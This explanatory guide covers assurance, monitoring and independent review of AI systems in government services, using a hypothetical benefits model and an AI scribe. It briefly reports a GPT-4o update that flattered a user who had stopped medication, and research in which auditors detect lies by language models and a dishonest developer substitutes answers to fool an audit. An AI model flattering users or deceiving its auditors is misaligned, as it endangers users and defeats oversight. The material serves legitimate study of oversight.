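When an incident occurs, Kapusta and colleagues want the team to understand its causes, limit the harm and prevent it from happening again. For the most severe incidents, CDDO requires a department to notify its AI governance board and the officials responsible for information risk and data protection within 24 hours.

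After an incident, reviewers should identify which claims in the assurance case were false. Suppose an AI scribe records the wrong drug, the doctor signs the note, and the patient takes the drug. The clinic first has to treat the patient and search for other notes with the same error. The vendor may then fix the scribe's error, but if the clinic accepted the scribe because doctors would catch its mistakes, that claim has failed too, and a better model won't make it true. The clinic needs to find out how often doctors read the notes before signing them.

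### A trigger with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. The benefits department now runs a more selective version of its model. Of the 10,000 claims that arrive each week, 400 contain an error, and the model flags 240 of them. It also flags 144 of the 9,600 correct claims, so about 62% of its 384 flags are right. The plan requires at least 55% of flagged claims to contain an error, because otherwise too many people wait for their money while staff check correct claims.

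Every quarter, the department draws 400 recent flagged claims at random and mixes them with unflagged ones, so the staff who recheck them can't tell which were flagged. This quarter, only 192 of the 400 flagged claims (48%) contain an error.

The standard error of that figure is √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 43% to 53%. The whole interval is below 55%, so the department concludes that the model has breached the threshold. CDDO requires a service to pause when it falls below the lower threshold on measures such as accuracy, and the department's plan applies the same rule here.

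| Who | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Head of data science | Report the breach to the senior responsible owner | Same day |
| Senior responsible owner | Suspend the model and return to fixed rules and random checks | Next working day |
| Head of claims | Clear the flagged claims that are still waiting | One week |
| Head of data science | Find the cause and propose a remedy | Two weeks |
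| Risk and compliance unit | Review the remedy and the results of a new sample | Before any restart |
| Senior responsible owner | Decide whether to restart, unless the assurance board objects in writing | After that review |

The 48% could have more than one cause. The model may have got worse and started flagging 259 correct claims a week instead of 144. Or a clearer form may have cut the number of claims with errors from 400 to 225. An unchanged model would then flag 135 of those and about 147 correct claims, so 48% of its flags would be right. The department can tell which happened by counting the flags each week. The total would rise from 384 to about 500 if the model had got worse, and fall to about 280 if claimants were making fewer mistakes. If claimants are making fewer mistakes, retraining may be pointless, and the department should ask whether it still needs the model.

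If the department had checked only 50 flagged claims and found errors in 24, the figure would still be 48%, but the interval would run from about 34% to 62%. The model could be far below the minimum or performing almost as well as at launch. If the true share had fallen to 48%, a sample of 50 would show a clear breach only about one time in six, compared with four times in five for a sample of 400.

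The plan therefore needs a rule for undecided results, or someone who wants to keep the model will report that the check "found no breach". One option is to require a larger sample within two weeks whenever the figure is below 55%. A stricter option is to suspend the model unless the whole interval is above 55%. A model as good as the one at launch would pass this stricter test about six times in seven with a sample of 400 claims, but only about one time in four with 50, so a department that wants the stricter rule has to pay for the larger sample.

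### When the supplier changes the model

Unlike the benefits department, which controls its own model, a clinic that buys a scribe may depend on a general-purpose model that another company runs and updates. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article based on research by The Future Society, describes a case in which a user said they had stopped their medication and ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you". Any health service built on that model could have passed its tests a week before the update, but those tests would not have covered the updated model.

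The same research examined 143 changelogs from five developers, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It classed 61.1% of updates as potentially increasing systemic risk and only 4.8% as focused on safety or security. The first category is broad enough to include new features and releases on new platforms, so the figure is a reason to examine updates rather than a count of harmful ones. Changelogs also omit changes that suppliers chose not to announce.

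In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience but is not publicly disclosed. A supplier can make such a change to the model itself or to the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the tools an agent can use, or the routing that determines which model answers.

**Version pinning** means calling a fixed, dated version of a model instead of a general name that always points to the latest one. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin. DeepSeek has changed the model behind its general name "deepseek-chat" several times since May 2024. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. One person did the scoring and a colleague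 audited the evidence. They used only public documents and ordinary access, so a large customer may be able to obtain more information. Pinning is only a partial safeguard, since the supplier can still change the filters around the model.

Customers can also look for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. It would cost about $0.14 a year in usage fees, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, and it distinguished changed models from unchanged ones at least as well in the researchers' benchmark. On live services it found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. Customers can keep such a model fixed if they download it and run it on their own computers,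 but not if they rent access to it. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two replied that they couldn't share details.

A detector of this kind can't show whether a change matters to a patient. For that, the clinic needs **regression tests**, which repeat the same checks on each version to see whether anything has got worse. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers write down how the model may behave, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that misses the required standard. In exploratory trials on several model versions, tests aimed at particular risks found declines that didn't show in overall scores. For example, a scribe's average score could improve while its notes got worse whenever a relative interpreted for the patient.

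Because outputs vary, the clinic also has to decide how many errors should trigger an alarm. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a choice between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose the clinic runs 300 test recordings every week through a scribe that normally names the wrong drug in 1% of notes. If errors occur independently, an alarm set at nine errors would go off by chance about once in five years. If the error rate rose to 4%, the alarm would go off in about 85% of weeks. An alarm set at five errors would catch more changes but go off by chance about once every five or six weeks, and staff would soon ignore it.

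The clinic can block an update only if its contract lets it control when the update arrives. Besides the notice of updates and the right to test that any buyer should settle before signing, the clinic needs a pinned version for a stated period. The right to test can't be taken for granted, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026), a preprint about assurance in the UK public sector, suggests that government contracts should require, as standard, access to raw logs and change logs good enough to detect silent updates. The security standards body HITRUST requires organisations to document, test and approve model changes before deployment, and to read the supplier's release notes when they upgrade, but those notes don't help with an update the supplier never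 mentions. The law firm Gowling WLG warns in *Procuring trust* that many of the most important controls lie in the testing evidence and the running of the service, not only in the drafting of the contract.

CDDO goes further than most contracts. It presumes that when a supplier changes a model, the service will pause until the department has revalidated it. In the highest risk tier, the service must halt until the senior responsible owner signs it off. A department can only pause the service if it knows about the change, so the rule depends on the supplier giving notice or the department detecting the change itself.

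The remaining protection is to **limit what the system is used for**. An agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools) might be allowed to prepare benefit payments but not release them, so after a bad update it could prepare the wrong payments but couldn't send the money. The department has to enforce that limit in its own payment system, because the supplier could change a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions. If a supplier offers no notice of updates, no pinned version and no permission to test, the department should use its product only for work that somebody will check in full.

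### Are UK government instruments thin after launch?

*Beyond the Questionnaire* argues that UK assurance is strong before launch and should be equally rigorous afterwards. Its author, a doctoral researcher at the University of Portsmouth, rated how thoroughly four frameworks cover four phases: preparation, going live, live operation, and learning from experience. The ratings ranged from "absent" through "implicit" and "partial" to "dense".

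The detailed ratings support a narrower criticism than the general argument makes. The UK government's *AI Playbook* gets the top rating, "dense", for live operation, but lower ratings for setting a baseline when a system goes live ("implicit") and for sharing lessons between departments ("partial"). The benefits department, for example, could tell why its model had breached the threshold only because it had a baseline of 384 flags in a normal week.

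The top rating for live operation may be generous. In the playbook's passage on operational monitoring, the UK government (2025) tells teams to monitor performance, release updates in a controlled way, stay able to go back to an earlier version, and watch for drift, but gives no measures, intervals or thresholds. CDDO's question bank also supports the preprint, since only 11 of its 146 questions concern monitoring and maintenance.

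Other UK documents weaken the case. CDDO's operating model dates from the month before the preprint but is not among the four frameworks the preprint rates. It includes triggers for pausing a service, five types of update with a response for each risk tier, and named people responsible for monitoring. Teams following it also define a baseline for drift during the pilot, though a pilot with few users may not show what is normal for the whole public. CDDO's *Service Assessment Question Bank* has 49 prompts for the live phase, and its AI-specific questions cover drift and fallback arrangements. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* also extends testing to ongoing monitoring.

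The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published three months after the preprint, partly addresses the complaint about shared learning. It encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. But this is voluntary, and a log of risks is not an account of what went wrong. The toolkit also says only that teams "may consider" reassessing the risks when the underlying model changes.

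The preprint is right about shared learning and largely right about baselines, but it's no longer fair to call UK guidance as a whole thin on live operation. The guidance is weaker in force than in coverage, because the most detailed rules are in CDDO's operating model, which CDDO publishes on a site it still labels an alpha version. The preprint's ratings come from one person, whose company builds tools for setting baselines and monitoring. The author discloses this, and anyone can check the ratings against the public frameworks. No department has tested the proposed model, so it's unknown whether it would help. The author suggests a trial in three to five departments that would measure, among other things, how quickly they notice problems.

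### The retirement review

Kapusta and colleagues include disposal in their definition of the lifecycle, but none of the ten activities in their "maintain" phase covers it. The UK playbook tells teams to know how to shut a system down securely, and suggests fallback processes so that critical services continue if an AI system ends. A retirement review should take place before the shutdown, while the people who understand the system still work on it.

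The first concern is records. A claimant may appeal a year after the benefits department switches off its model, and the department will then need to know which version flagged her claim, what data it used, and what staff found when they checked. The department can archive a working copy of a model it built, but the supplier of a rented model may have withdrawn that version. Abraham and Bucknall point out that settings which make a model's answers more repeatable don't guarantee that the same version will remain available. The department therefore has to save the inputs and outputs while the system is running. It also needs a date for deleting them, since they contain details of people's income and health.

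Other systems may depend on the one being shut down. Suppose the fraud team's software reads the model's flags each night. If the department switches the model off and the software treats missing flags as "no problem found", every claim will appear to have passed a check that no longer exists. The reviewer should ask for a list of everything that uses the model's output, including any newer model trained on its flags.

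A model's past decisions also continue to affect people after it is retired. Even when the invented model worked as intended, it flagged about 7,500 correct claims a year, and some of those claimants may have borrowed money or missed rent while they waited. The UK toolkit includes questions about whether there are procedures for putting such harm right and who is responsible for them. After retirement, the person responsible needs to be someone outside the project team, which will have disbanded. The flags may also remain in claimants' files, where a caseworker could take one as a reason for suspicion years later, so the department should remove those that proved wrong or clearly mark them as mistakes.

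## How does an independent reviewer examine an AI system?

An outside reviewer has to learn what was built and why from what people tell her and the records the organisation has kept, while a team reviewing its own system already knows. Kim and colleagues offer a complete method for outside reviews, with an interview script, a scoring sheet and a report template. To see how the method works, suppose the hypothetical benefits department hires an outside firm to examine its model for flagging claims.

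### Agreeing the scope

The firm first has to decide whether it can do the job. Accountants follow *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It allows a practitioner to accept an engagement only if she expects to obtain the evidence she needs and has suitable criteria, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable ones. The department's two-point limit on how much more often disabled people are wrongly flagged than others is suitable because two reviewers applying it to the same data would get the same answer. "The model treats people fairly" is not a suitable criterion because each reviewer would have to decide what it meant.

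The client may also try to restrict the work in advance. If the department refused to release any flagged claims, and the firm expected this to prevent it from reaching a conclusion, IAASB would require the firm to decline the job unless the law obliged it to accept. If the firm accepted, the department could truthfully tell ministers that an independent firm had reviewed the model, even if the review reached no conclusion.

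In the report template, the reviewer names the system and the date, and lists the people she interviewed and the material she examined. A reader can see from the list, for example, that she interviewed no claimants. The reviewer should add the model's version number.

### Interviews in six roles

Kim and colleagues ask the reviewer to identify a named person for each of six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a policy need into a technical problem, and developers prepare the data and train the model. Deployers pilot the system and fit it into existing work. End-users act on the system's output, and impacted communities are the people affected by the results. In the benefits department, the end-users are the staff who check flagged claims, and a disability organisation might speak for some of the people affected. One person can fill several roles.

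A grid of roles against lifecycle stages helps the reviewer decide whom to question about what. Its cells are left blank because responsibilities differ between systems.

The reviewer asks everyone some of the same questions at every stage, such as what they would change about the work and who should own the key decisions. Other questions depend on the person's role. She asks leaders which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down, deployers how they know when to roll the model back, and end-users how they use the output to make a decision.

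Asking several people about the same stage can expose disagreements that no document records. If the senior responsible owner says that staff check every flag within a week, and a claims officer says the queue is three weeks long, the reviewer knows to look into how long flags actually wait.

The reviewer also collects the data, source code, models and documentation. The code should include whatever the team used to analyse its test results, because a mistake in that analysis can make a poor model look good.

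### One row of the scoring sheet

The scoring sheet is a "maturity matrix", a table that describes poor, middling and good practice for each topic. The reviewer scores every topic twice, using the interviews to judge the process and the collected material to judge the outcome. The row paraphrased below covers organisational feasibility, or how well the system suits the way people already work.

| Score | Process | Outcome |
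|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team hasn't considered how people do the task now or where the AI would fit | The existing way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| 2. Basic | The team has looked at how people do the task now, but has gaps such as missing approval for the changes | The system suits some existing practices, but the changes it brings suit the organisation badly |
| 3. Intermediate | The team has approval and a good understanding of current work, but could have consulted more people or documents | The system suits most existing practices and, despite major changes, suits the organisation overall |
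| 4. Industry-leading | The team has approval and has fully considered how the system will fit or change current work | The system suits existing practices and the organisation |

Suppose the benefits team spent a month with claims staff and got their managers' agreement, but the finished model sends flags to a screen that staff rarely open. The process might score 3 and the outcome 2. A combined score would hide the difference. Kim and colleagues treat process and outcome as incomplete signs of quality, and don't try to show that a good process causes a good outcome.

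The wording is still open to interpretation. A system receives the lowest outcome score only if the old way of working is better in every relevant respect, so a model that makes four parts of the job worse and one part slightly better might avoid that score.

### From 82 scores to one grade

The template has 41 topics in five groups of lifecycle stages, and 82 scores in total. The worst result in a stage determines that stage's grade.

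| Worst result in the stage | Grade |
|---|---|
| A topic the reviewer can't score for lack of access | 1. Inadequate access to perform the evaluation |
| Lagging | 2. Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations |
| Basic | 3. The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice |
| Intermediate or better | 4. The system meets best practice and leading industry standards |

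The lowest stage grade then becomes the overall grade. Under this rule, unlike with Ontario's points total, strengths elsewhere can't offset a serious weakness.

The drawback is that one mistaken score can lower the whole grade. If a reviewer wrongly gives "Lagging" in 1% of scores and her mistakes are independent, 56% of engagements will have at least one false "Lagging" among the 82 scores (1 − 0.99⁸²), and a system that deserved a 4 would get a 2. A second reviewer should therefore check any score that determines the grade. Readers should also look at the stage grades and topic scores, which the template shows, because a department with one badly documented stage gets the same overall grade as one that did everything badly.

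The lowest grade can also obscure a serious fault. If the firm can't see the training data and also finds that nobody monitors the model, the first fact gives grade 1 and the second gives grade 2. If the firm reports the lower grade, the headline will be about access rather than the fault. A department that expected a 2 might even prefer to withhold a few files. The IAASB closes this loophole for accountants by requiring them to describe both the missing evidence and any material fault they know of. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

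The report ends with recommendations taken from the next level of the matrix. For example, if the team scored "Lagging" on organisational feasibility, the firm would tell it to find out how staff check claims today. At the next engagement, the firm can see whether the team did so.

### Two systems and six experts

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. They interviewed four people at a private firm about a tool that tagged business documents, which the firm had already decommissioned. They also interviewed seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Each interview took one to two hours.

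The document tool had problems that began before anyone trained a model. One leader said the project came about because the business was eager to show that it was doing something with AI, and there was little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Its designer described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used its tool wanted concrete information about how it affected people but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on that tool, and some of the earlier teams' knowledge was lost when they left.

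An accuracy test would have missed most of this. But the document tool had already failed, and it is easier to find the causes of a failure than to predict one. The researchers had also used interviews about that tool to design the matrix, so applying the matrix to the same tool was a weak test. Two members of the research team ran both pilots, so it is unclear whether someone outside the team would have found the same problems with the same materials.

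They also collected no data, performance records or documentation from either system, so the half of the method that scores outcomes remains untested. A firm that couldn't get this material from a client would have to give the lowest grade. Nobody from the affected communities took part, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all.

The six experts came from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. They gave their opinions after a presentation of about ten minutes, without using the method themselves. Most found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Three thought reviewers could make errors through lack of skill or inconsistent judgement, and one of them warned that such errors could be "quite severe". Another expert found the method too high-level. It also seemed less suitable for general-purpose AI, and some experts wanted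 changes for companies that build on another supplier's model. A lawyer at a car company couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory because it shows only that people can use the method and that it can reveal real problems. To show that the method improves systems, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to use it, follow all the teams for years, and compare the results. Even so, the pilots give good reason to interview end-users early, since doing so might have stopped the document tool before anyone built it.

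### What each level of access can support

A reviewer may see only a system's outputs, which researchers call black-box access, or may also have access to the model's internals, the training data, or the staff and their records. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more. These views are compatible, and newer experiments help show when a reviewer needs more access.

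In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the audited model it could see.

On a fairness task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor was reasonably large, while seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain most of what the auditor needs.

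In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The auditor's score was how often it would rank a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw scores and all its internal layers raised the average to about 0.69.

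This result qualifies a statement in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds only if the reviewer queries the real system. If the benefits department runs her test claims and emails her the answers, she can't tell from those alone whether they are genuine. She should run the test claims herself, on the version in use.

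The third task, scored on the same scale, was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Access to further layers added little. But the average for auditors with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

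The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and a better auditing method might do more with the same access. The benefits department therefore can't use the figures to decide how many files to release, but the figures do support choosing the access to suit the claim being checked.

| Access | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model wrongly flags disabled people at most two points more often than others | Whether answers that the department passes on are genuine |
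| Model internals | The answers belong to the claims that the reviewer sent | Whether the training data suited the job |
| Training data | None of the test claims appeared in training | What staff do with the flags |
| Staff and records | The team set the two-point limit before it saw the results | How the model handles kinds of claim that nobody has tested |

Even for the first row, the reviewer needs the results of the department's manual checks as well as the outputs to know which flags were wrong. She also can't work down the table and stop when she has enough, because she may learn more about how flags are used from an interview than from the full model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly argues that no single actor has a complete view. A company's own teams have the deepest view of the system, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled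 tests miss.

A firm with wide access can still limit what each of its staff sees. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that generalist auditors read policies and governance papers on ordinary company systems, while technical evaluators examine model weights and test logs in a "clean room" with no outside network and no way to export data. The benefits firm could use the same arrangement for claimants' medical details.

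A reviewer's right to access depends on the law and her contract. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), auditors of very large online platforms in the EU can request any necessary information at any time, including personal data, and the platform should give them access to its algorithms, test environments, staff and premises. In Britain, a new consortium has a year to identify what assurance providers need from their clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Until it finishes, each assurance firm has to negotiate what its clients will provide.

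### Tracing one decision

An AI system is auditable when an outsider can reconstruct what happened and check it. Access to records makes this possible only if the records exist and can be linked to one another. The simplest way to test whether a system is auditable is to pick one decision and trace it back through the records.

Suppose the model flagged a woman's claim on 3 March and her money arrived three weeks late. The reviewer would look for these records.

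| Record | What it should tell her |
|---|---|
| Decision log | What data the model received and what score it gave |
| Version record | Which model and threshold produced the flag |
| Test results | How that version performed, and on which claims |
| Approval | Who accepted that version, and which risks they accepted |
| Waiver | Which requirement the team didn't meet, who allowed this, and until when |
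| Change log | What the team altered between the approval and 3 March |
| Staff record | What the officer found, and when she released the money |

A reviewer may be unable to trace a model across the records even if each record is in order. If the model is listed only as "current" in the decision log and as "release candidate B" in the test report, nobody can show that the two entries refer to the same model. The department needs one identifier that appears in all seven records.

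The reviewer should choose the claim herself, because the department would offer one with a well-kept file. She should also trace in the other direction, from a waiver to the decisions it affected. A waiver that expired in January might still have been in use on 3 March.

Records can be wrong as well as missing, so a reviewer shouldn't accept a test report without checking it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors repeat a sample of a company's internal tests to confirm that the company ran them as described. They also recommend comparing release checklists and decision records with what staff say about how decisions are actually made.

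The reviewer's own files have to meet a similar standard. IAASB requires records that would let an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job understand the work, the evidence and the main judgements. A reviewer who finds something that contradicts her final conclusion on an important matter must record how she dealt with it. A second firm could then check the first one's conclusion without repeating every interview.

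### When a record is missing

A missing record can limit what the reviewer may conclude, even though it doesn't prove that anything went wrong. Accountants choose from four forms of conclusion, depending on whether the problem is missing evidence or a known fault, and on how much it affects.

| What the reviewer has found | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Enough evidence and no material fault | Unmodified: the claim holds |
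| A material gap or fault with a contained effect | Qualified: the claim holds "except for" that matter |
| A gap that could undermine the whole conclusion | Disclaimer: she gives no conclusion |
| A fault that undermines the whole claim | Adverse: the claim is false |

The firm's conclusion on the claim that the model stays within the two-point limit depends on which records exist and what they show. If the department has lost the check results for claims made by telephone, and these are a small share of the total, the firm could give a qualified conclusion that excludes them. If the version record is missing, the test results may belong to a different model, and the firm would have to disclaim a conclusion. IAASB also allows the firm to withdraw where the law permits. If all the records exist and show a gap of three points, the conclusion is adverse.

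Sometimes the reviewer can calculate whether a gap in the evidence matters. Suppose the department says that staff check at least 95% of flagged claims within a week. The firm draws 400 flagged claims at random, finds that staff checked four of them late, and can't find the records for another eight. Even if staff checked all eight late, they checked 388 of the 400 (97%) on time, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above 95%, so the firm can accept the department's statement.

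If 28 records are missing instead, the on-time share could be anywhere from 92% to 99%, so the four known failures no longer support the same conclusion. Ignoring the missing records and reporting that staff were on time in 368 of 372 cases would be a mistake, because the gaps may not be random. In a busy week, staff may both fall behind with their checks and neglect to record them.

The department's managers might offer to sign a statement that staff did the checks. The IAASB tells practitioners to request such statements, and to judge whether each one is reasonable and consistent with the other evidence. The firm has no other evidence about the 28 claims, so it would be relying on the department's word about what it came to check.

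### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants also state how much work supports a conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and does less work, perhaps examining fewer items and relying more on questions to staff. *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that the risk never falls to nil, so neither level is a guarantee.

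Readers can tell the level of assurance from the report's wording. With reasonable assurance, the firm would write that the model met the two-point limit in all material respects. With limited assurance, it would write that nothing had come to its attention to suggest that the model exceeded the limit. The second statement can sound as reassuring as the first, even though a reviewer who checks very little will also find nothing. The IAASB therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

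BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that these rules already answer many of the questions the AI field keeps trying to work out for itself, and that the hard part is choosing the criteria to assess systems against. The company audits AI, so it has a stake in the question, but the EU's experience suggests it is right about the hard part.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year that gives reasonable assurance, which the European Commission describes as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence. The audit covers duties such as explaining how their algorithms recommend content. Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The paper found that the auditors seemed reluctant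 to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully.

Much of the difficulty in reviewing an AI system comes from the criteria. In the audit report published by the social network X (2025), the company's responsibilities include selecting and interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks. The European Commission allows for this, since it has auditors base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks needs improvement, the auditor's conclusion should be "positive with comments". High confidence that a company has met its own benchmark may be worth less to the public than moderate confidence that it has met a good one. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, adds that without clear standards, an audit's value depends on which firm conducts it and how the key terms are defined.

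AI-specific standards don't yet fill this gap. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* points out that ISO 42006, a 2025 standard for those who audit an organisation's AI management, doesn't cover the assurance of individual systems. Kim and colleagues supply detailed criteria drawn from earlier research and their own experience, but no standards body has adopted them.

The two levels of assurance transfer to AI when the claim is narrow and the criterion is clear. Reviewers of AI can sometimes be more exact than accountants, who don't ordinarily put a number on their assurance. For example, if an AI scribe writes 299 correct notes in a row, a reviewer can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. No such calculation exists for the claim that a system is safe.

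IAASB lets a practitioner give separate conclusions at different levels of assurance in one report, which would suit the benefits model. The firm could give reasonable assurance that the model met the two-point limit from January to June, because it has the sample and the records. It could give limited assurance at most on whether staff treat a flag as proof of dishonesty, because it has only interviews and a few days of observation. It should give no assurance for July, when the department may install a new version.

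## What makes a reviewer independent and competent?

Anyone who relies on the outside firm's report on the benefits model has to ask about the firm's independence and its competence separately. The firm could follow every step of its method and still go easy on the department because it hopes to win next year's contract. Even if it is honest, it could miss a serious fault because nobody on its team knows how disabled people apply for benefits.

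### Five tests of independence

Contracts and accounts show who chose a reviewer, who pays her, who set the scope, who may publish the findings and whether she also sells advice. Because somebody can check these facts, they are a more useful guide to her independence than her own claim, which almost any reviewer can make.

A firm has a reason to be lenient if the department can replace it with a more lenient one next year. It faces similar pressure if the department pays it, especially if the department can withhold part of the fee. Whoever sets the scope can keep a weakness out of the report without editing it, for example by excluding claims made by telephone. If only the department can publish the report, claimants may never learn of a bad result. A firm that advised the department on its tests and later reviews them is checking its own work, with future advisory contracts at stake.

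The table applies the tests to four reviewers who might examine the benefits model. The entries show each reviewer's typical position, which a contract or law can change.

| Test | Internal audit team | Consultancy | Government institute | Non-profit evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The department | The department | Ministers, or the institute itself | The evaluator, if the department lets it in |
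| Who pays? | The department | The department | Taxpayers | Donors, sometimes clients |
| Who sets the scope? | The department's audit committee | The department, by contract | The institute, within its remit | The two sides negotiate |
| Who may publish? | The department | The department, unless the contract says otherwise | The institute, within secrecy rules | The evaluator, within any confidentiality agreement |
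| Does it sell advice? | No, but it may have advised the project team | Often | Rarely | Sometimes |

The consultancy is a third party, but it does little better on these tests than the department's own auditors. The institute does better, but it belongs to the same government as the department, so it would be more independent examining a private vendor's AI scribe. The job may also be outside its remit. The UK government says its AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI, which would exclude a model for checking benefit claims.

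The non-profit evaluator takes no money from the department but may depend on it for access. If the evaluator expects a harsh report to end that access, it has much the same reason to soften its findings as a firm that fears losing a fee.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from outside AI. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit from an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves.

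The plant audit system already had safeguards that might sound adequate for AI. Each audit team had four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified it every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

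The trial covered 473 plants around two cities, and the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
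- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old rules. The colleges found that 56% of readings met the legal limits, but the auditors had reported nearly 85%, so about 29% of readings were false passes. For boiler dust, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

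Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones. This matters for AI because it suggests that a reviewer's honesty depends partly on the terms of the job, and a client can't ensure an honest review just by choosing a firm with a good reputation.

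Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

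The four changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no checks could keep the extra money and audit as before, and one who faced checks but still needed plants to hire him would still profit from a reputation for leniency. The pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which is some separate evidence for paying by accuracy.

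Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. Software now picks the auditor, and the plants pay again, but at a fixed price. This suggests a more exact payment test, in which who pays matters less than whether the client can change the amount or take the work elsewhere.

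### How far the trial applies to AI

A second team can recheck some claims about AI, much as the colleges in Gujarat repeated dust readings at chimneys. If the firm reports that the benefits model meets its two-point limit, another firm can run the same test on the same saved version. This may even be easier than the rechecks in Gujarat, because the saved version stays the same, while a plant's emissions could change between the two visits. But there is no comparable test for a reviewer's judgement that managers seriously considered alternatives to AI.

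Credit ratings also involve judgement and show signs of the same problem, though the evidence is less rigorous. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

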